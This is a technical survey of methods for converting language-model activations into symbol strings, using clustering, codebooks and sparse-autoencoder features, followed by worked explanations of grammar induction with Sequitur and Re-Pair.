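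Each decision has about 120 sentences, so these codes would suit a grammar search. Okcu and colleagues counted how often individual clusters occurred but did not look for recurring sequences.

K-means also produces different clusters on different runs because it starts from random guesses. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their clustering with identical settings, the two groupings agreed at 0.614 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Halving or doubling the number of clusters lowered agreement only slightly, to 0.585 and 0.607. A rule found in the string from one run may therefore be absent from the next, even with the same network and text. It is safer to run k-means several times and keep the stretches of text that most runs group together as repeats. The code numbers can't be compared between runs.

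### Learning a summary before clustering

In Representational Effective Theory, Ustaomeroglu and Qu's method, a small network called an encoder compresses everything the model has computed at one layer, up to the current token, into the 128-number summary that the labels are based on. A second small network tries to predict the next token's summary from the current one. Training rewards accurate predictions, which favors keeping information that carries over from one token to the next and dropping information specific to a single word. A summary that never changed would be perfectly predictable but useless, so the prediction target comes from a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly, which is enough in practice to prevent this.

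For comparison, they ran the same clustering on GPT-OSS-20B's raw hidden states at the same layer (layer 11), on 128 principal components, and on the features of two sparse autoencoders. One was a temporal sparse autoencoder, whose training encourages some features to change slowly between neighbouring tokens. Each run used 64 clusters, and the averages below come from 600 mathematics solutions not used in training.

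| Input to k-means | Changes of cluster per 100 tokens | Average run, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw hidden states | 75.5 | 1.33 |
| Principal components | 76.9 | 1.31 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 73.5 | 1.36 |
| Temporal sparse-autoencoder features | 36.0 | 3.07 |
| Learned summary | 26.3 | 4.05 |

The raw states changed cluster at three tokens out of four, and the PCA result shows that reducing dimensions alone does not fix this. With the 64 clusters merged into 12 groups, the learned summary changed group only 10.9 times per 100 tokens. Writing each run of consecutive tokens in the same group as one symbol shortens a 2,000-token solution to about 220 symbols.

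The encoder's access to earlier tokens seems to explain only a small part of why the summaries change slowly. Summaries from a version of the encoder that receives only the current hidden state still changed cluster just 31.9 times per 100 tokens, so each state already contains slowly changing information alongside word-level detail. Simple averaging recovers less of this slowly changing information. In the scene-change stories, Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured how much more similar tokens were to their own scene than to other scenes. The difference was 0.08 for raw states, 0.24 for an average over four tokens and 0.64 for the summary.

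Having few symbol changes doesn't by itself make a string useful, since a string that repeats one symbol throughout has none. A summary that favours lasting information may also miss short computations, such as a network opening and closing a quotation within five tokens. The method therefore suits a search for phases of reasoning better than a search for fast, local operations. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also use the accuracy of the predictions to compare summaries, which could help in choosing symbols.

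### Whether the labels describe the reasoning

To test whether the 12 groups mean anything, Ustaomeroglu and Qu had GPT-5.4 name them from example passages. For each of 100 solutions, one language model then described the course of the reasoning from the text, and another described it from the group names alone, with one name per 50 tokens. Five other models rated how similar the two descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 10. The learned summary averaged 5.74, the temporal sparse autoencoder 4.86 and the ordinary sparse autoencoder 3.52.

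The best method scored just under 6, which the scoring instructions define as moderate overlap. A vague account that fits any mathematics solution (set up the problem, do some algebra, write the answer) would presumably earn a few points too. The three methods also supplied different kinds of information. The learned summary gave one named group per window, the temporal autoencoder gave its strongest single feature, and the ordinary autoencoder gave its ten strongest features, each described only by five words that activate it. The closest comparison to the learned summary is the temporal autoencoder after the same clustering into 12 groups, which scored 4.09. Clusters of raw hidden states have no score, so the only evidence against them is the rapid changes and the examples inspected.

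In the steering test, Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose a cluster associated with resolving ambiguity. While the model was answering, they pushed its hidden state in the direction that brought the summary closer to that cluster's centroid. They then counted expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "let's check" in the answers. On 30 of 33 prompts, the steered answer contained at least one more of these than the unsteered answer. Steering with sparse-autoencoder features achieved this on 20 of 33, although Ustaomeroglu and Qu had spent more effort tuning that method.

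One extra "maybe" is a lenient threshold. With a minimum of three extra expressions, the cluster still led, with a count of 23 against 16 for the better of two autoencoder recipes. A random push of the same size would be a useful comparison, because any disturbance might make a model hesitate. Okcu and colleagues included this comparison when they tried to change their agent's next move by adding a direction associated with another move. The agent switched to the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction.

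Single examples from the steering work are more persuasive than the word counts. When asked to add the numbers from 1 to 11, the model normally added them one at a time. Steering it towards a cluster that GPT-5.4 had named "known formula retrieval" made it use the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead. For the sum from 1 to 61, it always used the formula, and no steering could make it add the terms one by one. So at least some clusters correspond to states that influence which of its available methods the model uses to solve a problem. These examples are evidence about single symbols, but steering towards one cluster can't show whether a recurring sequence of symbols reflects a recurring computation.

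### Building the symbols into the network

All these methods label the activations of an unchanged network. One can also retrain the network so that its activations are discrete. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, did this by inserting a codebook, a list of learned vectors called codes, at many points in a transformer. At each point, the network replaces its activation with the sum of the k codes that have the highest cosine similarity to it. (This k is not the number of clusters.) With k = 1, each activation passed on is a single code, so representing it with a symbol loses no information.

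They tested the idea on sequences generated by a finite-state machine (also called an automaton), so the allowed transitions were known. The machine had 100 states, written as two-digit numbers, and each state had ten allowed successors. A small transformer learned to continue sequences such as 18, 00, 39. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward blocks process each token separately. Without codebooks, 96.77% of the transitions it generated were allowed. With one code for each attention head and one for each feed-forward block, 63.65% were. Guessing states at random would give 10%.

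Most of the drop in accuracy came from the feed-forward blocks. Accuracy was 96.39% with one code per attention head and no codebooks elsewhere. Using 128 codes at a time in both the attention heads and the feed-forward blocks brought accuracy back to 95.82%, but each component then has a set of 128 codes at every token, which is no longer a convenient symbol.

Tamkin and colleagues analysed the weaker network, the one with a single code everywhere, and found codes that identified particular states with an average precision of 97.1%, against 70.5% for the best single neurons. Then, while the network was processing one state, they replaced the codes in its feed-forward blocks with codes belonging to another state. Over 500 random transitions, the predictions shifted almost entirely to those appropriate for the other state. Changing only one feed-forward block, or only the attention heads,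 had a much smaller effect, so the network stores its state across several blocks. A string made from one block's codes would therefore give an incomplete record of the computation, even in this very simple setting.

Accuracy fell more on natural language. A model with 410 million parameters, retrained on Wikipedia articles with eight codes per attention head, predicted the next token correctly 46.7% of the time, down from 50.5%. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters was as accurate as the retrained one.

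The choice between labelling and retraining depends on what one wants to know. In a retrained network, the same code at two places means that the component passed on exactly the same vector, and swapping codes is a clean experiment. But the repeats belong to the new network, which may have rearranged its computations to work with the codebooks. Labels on an unchanged network describe the model people actually use, but two vectors with the same label may still differ in ways that affect the output. In preliminary experiments, Tamkin and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and trained only the codes. Performance was much worse, evidently because the original network relies on details that the nearest code leaves out.

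Researchers can test any set of clusters by replacing each activation with its centroid during a run and measuring how much worse the predictions get. If they get only slightly worse, the symbols preserve most of the information that later layers use. If they get much worse, the symbols may still describe one aspect of the computation well, but they can't be treated as a full record of it.

Later work has mostly returned to labelling. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trains an encoder, a codebook and a decoder on its hidden states, with the decoder trained to rebuild the original vectors from the codes. The paper presents this as a way to handle more data than clustering can. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery* uses k-means to place the initial codes, partly to avoid "dead" codes that are never assigned to any vector. During training it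 picks at random among the closest codes. This is harmless in training, but equal vectors in a symbol string must always get equal symbols, so the final labels should always use the nearest code. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) does build discrete codes into a model's reasoning, but it derives them from images of written reasoning steps, not from the hidden states of an existing network.

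### What a table of transitions leaves out

Researchers who turn reasoning traces into cluster codes usually summarize them by counting which code follows which. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divided the written reasoning of three language models into steps, clustered the steps into five states, and estimated the probability of moving from each state to every other. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Does It Think?*, used the same approach with seven states on three models and six sets of problems. They also measured how much the hidden states reorganize from layer to layer during a step, and found lower values at certain of the seven states in wrong solutions.

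Yu and colleagues represent each step in a way that makes repeats unlikely. They multiply the step's matrix of token vectors by its own transpose, add the result to the total from all earlier steps, and describe the step by the 64 largest eigenvalues of the sum. These eigenvalues measure how much the vectors extend along their main directions, and adding another step can never make them smaller. Unless one rescales them, the clusters will partly reflect how far the solution has progressed. This construction also produces some of the regular order that Yu and colleagues take as a sign that their states are meaningful. Describing each step by its own vectors alone would be better for finding repeats.

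The table itself has a more general limitation, because it records only pairs of neighbouring codes. Compare these two strings:

abcdbeabcdbe

abeabcdbcdbe

Both strings contain the pairs ab, bc, cd, db and be twice and ea once, so their transition tables are identical. In both, b is followed by c half the time and by e half the time. But the first string is abcdbe written twice, while the longest sequence that occurs twice without overlap in the second has only three letters. In the first string, c always follows ab and e always follows db, so the letter before b determines the letter after it. If b stood for checking a result, the model's next step would depend on what it had checked, but the table would show only an even split.

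Extending the table to cover longer histories makes it grow quickly. With five states, a table of pairs has 25 entries. A table that predicts the next state from the previous seven has 390,625, far more than the number of steps in most collections of reasoning traces, so nearly all its entries would be empty. Grammar induction avoids this problem by storing only sequences that recur, whatever their length. The small table is still useful as a baseline. Yu and colleagues generate artificial traces from theirs, and if a long repeat is common in the real strings but rare in the artificial ones, pairs of neighbouring states can't explain it.

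## Turning active sparse-autoencoder features into symbols

A sparse autoencoder describes each activation vector by a list of active features. People can often work out what a feature means by reading the texts where it fires, which makes features attractive as symbols. But each token activates a set of features, often dozens, and a grammar induction program takes only one symbol per step.

Using the whole set of active features as the symbol rarely works. Suppose 64 features are active at a token, and each has a 0.95 chance of being active again when the network repeats the computation. If the features vary independently, all 64 will be active again with probability 0.95⁶⁴, or about 0.04. For a repeat three tokens long, this would happen at every token only about once in 19,000 times. With 20 active features per token, the chances are 0.36 for one token and 0.05 for three. Real features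 tend to be correlated, which raises these probabilities, but the calculation also leaves out features that are active only at the second occurrence, which lower them.

### From a set to one symbol

This example uses the five tokens “ Anna slept “ Ben and six features: Q for an opening quotation mark, N for a first name, V for a verb, A for the word "Anna", B for the word "Ben", and P for a position near the start of a paragraph. A quotation mark followed by a name occurs twice, so a good method should find that repeat. The last three columns show the symbols from three methods.

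| Token | Active features and values | Strongest feature | Exact set | Watch-list of Q and N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| “ | Q 5, P 2 | Q | a | Q |
| Anna | N 4, A 3, P 2 | N | b | N |
| slept | V 6, P 1 | V | c | o |
| “ | Q 5 | Q | d | Q |
| Ben | B 4, N 3 | B | e | N |

Using the strongest feature for each token gives QNVQB, in which QN occurs only once because "Ben" activates its own feature more strongly than the general one for names. Using the exact set of active features gives five different symbols. Using the watch-list, with o for tokens where neither feature is active, gives QNoQN, in which QN occurs twice.

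Keeping only the strongest feature is simple, but it discards the other active features, and a small change in activation can change the symbol when the top two features are close. The strongest feature also tends to reflect the wording of the text. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) note in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that features often respond to shallow patterns such as "The" at the start of a sentence, and a string of such features is close to a copy of the text.

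A watch-list discards every feature the analyst didn't choose. Five features give at most 32 combinations, and all five match between two occurrences with probability 0.77 under the same assumptions as before. But the analyst has to guess in advance which features matter, which loses much of the benefit of searching without a hypothesis. Choosing features by a general rule, such as how often or how long they are active, partly avoids this problem.

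Grouping similar features loses the distinctions within each group, and the result depends on what "similar" means. The analyst can group features that tend to be active together (a "feature family" in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026)) or features whose directions in activation space are close. If an autoencoder has separate features for algebra and geometry, they may rarely be active at the same token, so grouping by direction has a better chance of joining them. Several groups can still be active at one token, so the analyst has to keep only the strongest group or track a few.

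A hash can give similar sets the same symbol without anyone choosing features. MinHash, a standard method for finding near-duplicate documents, puts all the features in one random order and represents each set by its first member in that order. The probability that two sets get the same symbol equals their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two sets of 64 features that share 61 have a similarity of 61/67, so they get the same symbol 91% of the time, whereas they would never match if each distinct set had its own symbol.

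This method produces some false matches. Two sets that share only ten features still match about 8% of the time. Using three random orders and joining the three results into one symbol cuts this to 0.06%, but the similar sets then match only 75% of the time. The symbol also records a random member of the set, which may be unrelated to the computation of interest.

The last option is to keep the sets and replace the grammar with sequential pattern mining. This method comes from the study of shopping records, where each visit is a set of goods (an itemset) and the analyst wants to know what people buy on later visits. A pattern is an ordered list of sets, and it occurs wherever the active features at successive steps include those sets, even if other features are also active. In the example, the program finds two occurrences of {Q} followed by {N} without a watch-list. It also finds two of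 {P} followed by {P}, at tokens 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, but this pattern is of little interest.

Itemset mining fits the data better than any method that forces a set into one symbol, but it is harder to run. A set of 64 features has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ subsets, too many to try. Because a pattern can't occur more often than any of its parts, the program stops extending a pattern once its count falls below a minimum. Standard programs such as PrefixSpan count how many separate sequences contain a pattern, so the analyst has to cut a long text into sentences or documents first. These programs also usually allow gaps between the steps of a pattern, which the analyst has to limit to find runs of consecutive tokens. The output is a flat list of patterns, without the hierarchy of rules that a grammar provides.

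### Dense features

Dense features, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, cause problems for every method that uses whole sets of active features. If a feature is active on 30% of tokens, it has the same state (active or inactive) on two unrelated tokens 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²). Ten independent features like this all match only 0.4% of the time, so whole sets rarely match. In itemset mining, dense features instead produce too many patterns by chance. A feature active on half of all tokens would be active at three tokens in a row about 1,250 times by chance in a text of 10,000 tokens.

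Dense features seem to reflect something the network represents, rather than noise from training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, using Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They removed the directions that dense features represent from one layer's activations, then trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned far fewer dense features than before. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features had no such effect.

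Some sparse-autoencoder features track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or context. These features will differ if the network performs the same computation early in one sentence and late in another. Other features seem to change their meaning from text to text. One pair distinguished casino facts from looking for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one feature or the other and asked a language model which feature's examples the output resembled. For this pair, the answer was unclear in 4.3% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71.1% when they came from other texts.

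A repeat of such a feature within one document could therefore mark a return to an earlier topic, but the same symbol would mean something else in another document. It seems best to leave dense features out of the main string and record them in a separate string. Many of them come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so a single three-valued symbol can show whether the first feature, the second, or neither is active.

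### Splitting and absorption

An autoencoder with a larger dictionary often replaces one general feature with several specific ones, which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase l and another for tokens starting with an uppercase L. They didn't consider this a serious problem, because both features are easy to identify. It is more serious for exact matching, because "large" and "Large" get different symbols. *Tree SAE* (2026) notes that larger dictionaries make splitting worse, so dictionary size partly determines how specific the symbols are.

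Absorption is harder to notice. Using separate features for the word "short" and for its first letter means two features are active whenever the word occurs. The autoencoder can use just one by adding the "starts with S" direction to its feature for "short" and leaving the general "starts with S" feature inactive at that word. The reconstruction is just as good with fewer active features, so training favors the change.

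Chanin and colleagues found this in an autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One feature seemed to detect words starting with S but stayed inactive on "short", where a feature for the word itself carried the information about the first letter. When they removed the S direction from the "short" feature, switching that feature off no longer had much effect on the model's answer about the first letter. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones.

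Absorption causes a feature's symbol to be missing from the string at particular words. *Tree SAE* gives the example of a feature for female names that fires on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", because "Lily" has its own feature. A repeated pattern of a quotation mark and a female name would then match at "Mary" but not at "Lily". Itemset mining would also miss the pattern at "Lily", because it tolerates extra features but not missing ones.

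Grouping is unlikely to fix these gaps, because the "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", and the two features aren't active together. If the analyst knows which concept to follow, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled activations) may be better. No autoencoder feature matched the probe's accuracy on the first-letter task, and its yes-or-no output can go into the string like any other feature.

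Later work measures absorption more systematically. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains the absorption score in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders. If the main feature for "starts with S" misses three of ten such words and other features make up for it, the score is 30%. The paper also finds that autoencoders with few active features show more absorption. For symbol strings, smaller sets of active features are easier to match but more often lack a feature that should be there.

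New training methods reduce the problem. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that rises when one concept is spread over two features with similar directions. Suppose a concept has the value 1 in 100 examples. If one feature covers them all, its activations form a column of 100 ones, which has length √100 = 10. If two features cover 50 examples each, their columns each have length √50 ≈ 7.07, for a total of 14.1. An ordinary penalty that adds up the activation values is 100 in both cases, so it doesn't discourage the split.

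On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 features, this penalty reduced splitting and absorption without making the reconstruction worse. Matryoshka autoencoders reduced both further but reconstructed activations somewhat less accurately. They train nested dictionaries, so a small set of general features must reconstruct the activation without help from the specific ones. A symbol string discards most of the detail anyway, so the Matryoshka design may well be the better choice for finding repeats. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reduces absorption by disrupting which words occur together during training. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the same units represent a feature in every input, which is the property that matters most for a symbol string.

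### Thresholds and changing dictionaries

A feature whose value stays close to its threshold switches on and off from token to token, much as a SAX string alternates between two letters when the value is near a breakpoint. With a threshold of 1, the values 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 give on, off, on. With two thresholds, so that the feature switches on above 1 and off only below 0.5, it stays on for all three tokens. Some autoencoders instead keep a fixed number of the largest values, so a feature can also switch off because the values of other features have risen.

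*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that an accurate autoencoder must give some neighbouring activations different active sets if the activations near a given point lie on a smooth surface with m dimensions and the autoencoder may use only K features, where K is no larger than m. The paper also reports that the activations of two language models occupy more dimensions as a text gets longer. Repeats may therefore be harder to match late in a long text than near its start, even if the network does the same thing in both places.

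Retraining the autoencoder may produce a dictionary with different features. Bhalla and colleagues describe the features of standard autoencoders as unstable, citing Paulo and Belrose (2025). As with k-means, the safest check is to rerun the analysis, here with a second dictionary, and compare where the repeated sequences occur.

### Features that change more slowly

Ordinary features produce unsteady strings, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu's clusters showed. Since 2025, several groups have trained autoencoders whose features last longer or describe longer stretches of text. None of these groups has looked for repeated sequences, so we have to use other measurements to judge how well their features would work as symbols.

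Bhalla and colleagues train Temporal SAEs on pairs of neighbouring tokens, though the SAEs still encode one token at a time. They reserve 20% of the features as a high-level group. Training pushes this group's activations to be similar at neighbouring tokens, and to differ between unrelated texts so that the features don't stay constant. Bhalla and colleagues measure smoothness by taking each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, dividing it by the change in the activation vector, and averaging over features. Lower scores mean smoother features. On Gemma-2-2B, the high-level group scored 0.10, against 0.15 for the matching group in a Matryoshka autoencoder.

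The full set of features scored 0.13, the same as a standard autoencoder, so a string would need to use the high-level group alone, and even then the benefit is uncertain. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their own Temporal SAEs and got the same scores for the two groups on Gemma-2-2B. But on the smaller Pythia-160M, their high-level group was rougher than the low-level one (0.18 against 0.11), whereas Bhalla and colleagues had found it smoother (0.09 against 0.17).

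A variant that compares each token with a random earlier token instead of its immediate neighbour looks promising for long phases. In tests on Pythia-160M, its features were 11 percentage points better at identifying which exam question a token came from, but 10 points worse at identifying the token's part of speech.

#### Learning how long each feature lasts

Persistent SAEs don't decide in advance which features should be slow. Each feature has a state h, which combines its previous state with its new activation a:

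hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ.

The autoencoder trains on sequences of 256 tokens, learns a separate λ for each feature, and reconstructs each activation vector from the states. A state that gets no new activation halves after one token if λ = 0.5 and after about 69 tokens if λ = 0.99.

Most features were fast. The slowest 1% had a smoothness score of 0.03 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.14 for all the features of a standard autoencoder, and the reconstruction was equally accurate. When Luo and colleagues joined exam questions on different subjects, the slow features identified the current subject almost as well as features chosen using subject labels.

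This autoencoder would probably give the steadiest runs of those that work token by token, but part of that steadiness comes from the formula. If a feature with λ = 0.99 fires once at the start of a text, its state is still a tenth of its initial value 230 tokens later, whatever the network does in between. Counting every state above zero as active would therefore make runs much too long. It would also make the sets larger, because the limit of 20 active features applies to the new activations, not to the states.

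Good evidence suggests that the persistence is, on average, more than an artefact of the formula. Luo and colleagues first studied standard autoencoders, which have no such memory, and found that after a feature fired, later activation vectors stayed closer to its direction in normal documents than in documents made of sentences from different sources. To find where a slow phase really ends, one could set a threshold on the state and check when the feature last received a new activation.

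#### Separating what the context predicts

Lubana and colleagues' Temporal Feature Analysis splits each activation vector into two parts. An attention module predicts one part from earlier tokens, and a standard sparse code describes the new information that remains. They trained it on Gemma-2-2B activations from a billion tokens. They then separated the activations into slow and fast components and measured how similar each code was to these components, on a scale where 1 means identical structure.

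| Code | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Standard autoencoders | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, new part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Clustering the predictable part of a story gave clusters that corresponded to successive events, while clustering standard features gave groups of similar words scattered through the text. The predictable part should therefore give runs as long as a scene, probably the longest of any token-by-token method. But it is dense, with no limit on how many features are active, so it needs clustering to produce symbols. The new part is sparse and could give a second string for short operations, but each set of active features would still have to be turned into a symbol, as with any standard autoencoder.

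#### One set for a whole reasoning step

In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) produce one set of active features per reasoning step, dividing steps at punctuation or line breaks. The encoder reads the problem, the earlier steps and the current step. The decoder must generate the current step from the earlier text and the sparse code, so the code needs to hold only what is new. The encoder and decoder start as copies of a small language model, and the training texts include solutions written by other models. The features therefore describe how this encoder represents written steps, not the activations of the model that wrote them.

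A classifier using these features was 79% to 81% accurate at judging whether steps in school mathematics problems were correct. The best features from a token-level autoencoder reached 74%, and always giving the more common answer was right 70% of the time. On harder problems, the token-level features were slightly better.

The string would be much shorter, with one symbol per step, but there is no reason to expect longer runs, because leaving out what earlier steps already contain makes neighbouring codes differ more. The sets are also large. In the version built on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 29% of the dimensions were active on average, and the Jaccard similarity between codes was 0.67. With one random order, MinHash would give two typical steps the same symbol about two-thirds of the time, so it would need several orders to tell them apart. The version built on Llama-3.2-1B had a similarity of 0.31,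 so its steps would be easier to tell apart.

#### Averaging over chunks and turns

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains sparse autoencoders on activations of Qwen3.5-9B averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. The Mean-Chunk version reconstructs the average of the chunk it receives. In a random sample of its features, 34.8% represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for a standard token-level autoencoder. The Cross-Chunk version predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk, which the language model processes separately. A topic shared by the two chunks helps with this prediction, while details of wording rarely do.

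Given one chunk, Cross-Chunk's features ranked the other chunk from the same document among the top five candidates 77.0% of the time, although the two shared few words. The best token-level autoencoder's features did so 64.1% of the time. Neighbouring chunks also shared more active features than chunks from different documents, and this difference was largest for Cross-Chunk. Cross-Chunk is therefore the natural choice for long, steady runs of topics. Mean-Chunk may suit phases of reasoning better, because its features still detected backtracking after the researchers removed cue words like "wait".

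Neither solves the set-to-symbol problem. Both use an average of 128 active features per chunk, and under the earlier assumptions two such sets match exactly about 0.1% of the time. A 10,000-token text also gives only 78 chunks of 128 tokens.

Turn-averaged autoencoders describe a whole conversation turn with about 128 features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that a token-level autoencoder produces that many for every token, so a turn of 500 tokens would have 64,000 active features to interpret. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports training the autoencoders on about 1.6 million turns from chatbot conversations. A language model then compared feature descriptions with a summary of the turn, and chose the turn-averaged features over those from other methods in 87.9% of comparisons.

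The same features were less accurate than token-level features at picking out the right turn from ten candidates (73.9% against 95.0%). This may be an advantage for finding repeats, because two different turns can match only if the features leave out some of what distinguishes them. One conversation in the study went from refusal to compliance and then to repetitive nonsense over 14 turns. With suitable symbols, a search across many conversations could show whether that sequence is common. However, with one symbol per turn, a conversation of that length would produce a string of only 14 symbols.

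An autoencoder also has to be applied to the same length of text it was trained on. When the researchers applied the turn-averaged autoencoder to single tokens, its squared error was 1.8 times the size of the signal, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere. The token-level autoencoder had an error of 0.16 on single tokens but 0.36 on averages over turns. Anyone who wants one symbol per window should therefore train an autoencoder on windows, or encode each token separately and combine the features.

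## Inducing a grammar from the string

Once the activations have been turned into a string of symbols, by whichever method, the next step is to find the substrings that recur in it. Sequitur builds its grammar while reading the string from left to right. Re-Pair and byte-pair encoding count pairs over the whole string before each replacement. All three are fast but can miss a repeat that a person would spot at once. Their performance has been measured on text, program code and similar files, not on network activations.

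### Sequitur

Sequitur keeps a grammar that generates everything it has read so far, with a start rule, S, that stands for the whole string. Nevill-Manning and Witten (1997), who describe the program in *Identifying Hierarchical Structure in Sequences*, define it by two constraints:

- No pair of adjacent symbols appears more than once in the grammar.
- Every rule except S has at least two uses.

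When a symbol arrives, Sequitur appends it to S, which creates a new pair at the end. It then checks the constraints.

1. If the pair occurs nowhere else in the grammar, Sequitur records it and reads the next symbol.
2. If the pair is the whole right-hand side of an existing rule, Sequitur replaces it with that rule's symbol.
3. If the pair occurs anywhere else, Sequitur makes a new rule for it and replaces both copies.
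4. If a replacement leaves some rule with only one use, Sequitur deletes that rule and writes its contents back in the place that used it.

Each replacement creates new pairs, so the program repeats these checks until both constraints hold. The two copies of a pair must not overlap, so the string aaa produces no rule.

Here is the whole process for the string abcdbcabcdbc.

| Symbol | What Sequitur does | Grammar afterwards |
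|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5: a, b, c, d, b | Finds no repeated pair | S → abcdb |
| 6: c | Finds bc twice and makes B | S → aBdB, B → bc |
| 7: a | Finds no repeated pair | S → aBdBa, B → bc |
| 8: b | Finds no repeated pair | S → aBdBab, B → bc |
| 9: c | Replaces bc with B, finds aB twice and makes C | S → CdBC, B → bc, C → aB |
| 10: d | Finds Cd twice, makes D and deletes C | S → DBD, B → bc, D → aBd |
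| 11: b | Finds no repeated pair | S → DBDb, B → bc, D → aBd |
| 12: c | Replaces bc with B, finds DB twice, makes A and deletes D | S → AA, A → aBdB, B → bc |

The finished grammar has eight symbols on its right-hand sides, compared with 12 in the string. A stands for abcdbc, and B stands for the bc that occurs twice inside it. C and D were temporary because Sequitur makes a long rule by starting with a short one and replacing it with longer ones as the match continues.

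The University of Washington's lecture slides *Sequitur* (2004) give a short proof that the running time is proportional to the length of the string. The proof uses the quantity 2s − r, where s is the number of symbols on all right-hand sides and r is the number of rules. Appending a symbol raises this quantity by 2, using an existing rule lowers it by 2, and making or deleting a rule lowers it by 1. Appending all n symbols of a string therefore raises it by 2n in total. Since every rule has at least one symbol, the quantity stays positive, so Sequitur can carry out at most 2n of the operations that lower it. In the example, it carried out eight of these operations for 12 symbols.

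Each operation also takes roughly constant time. Sequitur stores each rule as a linked list, so it can insert or remove symbols without moving the others, and it looks up pairs in a hash table instead of searching the grammar. On a 1990s workstation, Nevill-Manning and Witten processed a novel of 760,000 characters in 16 seconds.

### What one wrong symbol does

Suppose the ninth symbol comes out as e instead of c, perhaps because an activation fell just across a cluster border. The string is now abcdbcabedbc, and Sequitur produces

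S → aBCabeC, B → bc, C → dB.

This grammar has 11 symbols, so it saves only one. The six-symbol repeat is gone, and the longest rule left is C, which stands for dbc. Both halves still begin with ab, but no rule represents this pair because Sequitur had already put the first b into B when it read the second ab.

Errors like this will be common in strings made from activations. If each symbol independently has a 90% chance of coming out the same when the network repeats a computation, a six-symbol sequence repeats exactly 53% of the time and a 20-symbol sequence only 12%. A long computation may therefore appear in the grammar as several short rules with no obvious connection.

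Short rules are also weak evidence. *Exact Algorithms and Complexity of the Smallest Grammar Problem* (Chen, 2026) gives a formula for how much a rule saves. If a rule has m symbols on its right-hand side and is used r times, replacing each use with those symbols and deleting the rule makes the grammar longer by r(m − 1) − m symbols. Rule A in the first grammar saves 2 symbols, and rule C in the damaged grammar saves none.

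Sequitur makes many rules like C because it makes a rule for any pair of symbols that occurs twice, even by chance. Sorting the rules by how much they compress the string is a quick way to put the least interesting ones last.

### Re-Pair and byte-pair encoding

Re-Pair works on the complete string. Larsson and Moffat (2000) describe the approach in *Offline Dictionary-Based Compression*, where the program uses the full message to build its dictionary before encoding anything. It keeps replacing the most frequent pair until no pair occurs twice. On the string from the first example, it goes through these stages:

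abcdbcabcdbc → aBdBaBdB → CdBCdB → DBDB → AA.

Re-Pair first replaces bc, which occurs four times. After that, several pairs are equally frequent, and the program here takes the leftmost. The resulting grammar has five rules of two symbols each, including S. C and D are each used only once, and replacing them with their contents gives Sequitur's grammar. On the damaged string, Re-Pair gives the same grammar as Sequitur without this step.

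The two programs differ on abcabdbcbc, an example from NACLO's *Sequitur*, a solution sheet for a computational linguistics contest.

| Program | Grammar | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Sequitur | S → AcAdBB, A → ab, B → bc | 10 |
| Re-Pair | S → aBabdBB, B → bc | 9 |

The substring bc occurs three times, but Sequitur's grammar shows only two of them. Sequitur made a rule for ab first, and that rule contains the b of the first bc. Re-Pair counted the whole string first and started with bc. Counting a rule's uses in a Sequitur grammar can therefore miss occurrences. To find them all, one can expand the rule into ordinary symbols and search the original string for that sequence.

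Nevill-Manning was aware of the problem with early choices, and his thesis, *Inferring Sequential Structure* (1996), includes a method for reparsing the string when a better division becomes apparent.

#### Ties

Re-Pair doesn't depend on reading order in this way, but it does depend on how it breaks ties. Kozma and Voderholzer (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Byte-Pair Encoding*, give the string aabaaaba, which is just aaba written twice. The pairs aa, ab and ba each occur twice without overlap. If the program starts with ab, it goes on to find the whole repeat:

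aabaaaba → aXaaXa → YaYa → ZZ.

If Re-Pair starts by replacing aa with X in aabaaaba, it gets XbXaba. No pair occurs twice in that string, so Re-Pair stops without finding that the original is aaba written twice. Sequitur also misses the repeat, because it reads from the left and aa is the first pair to recur.

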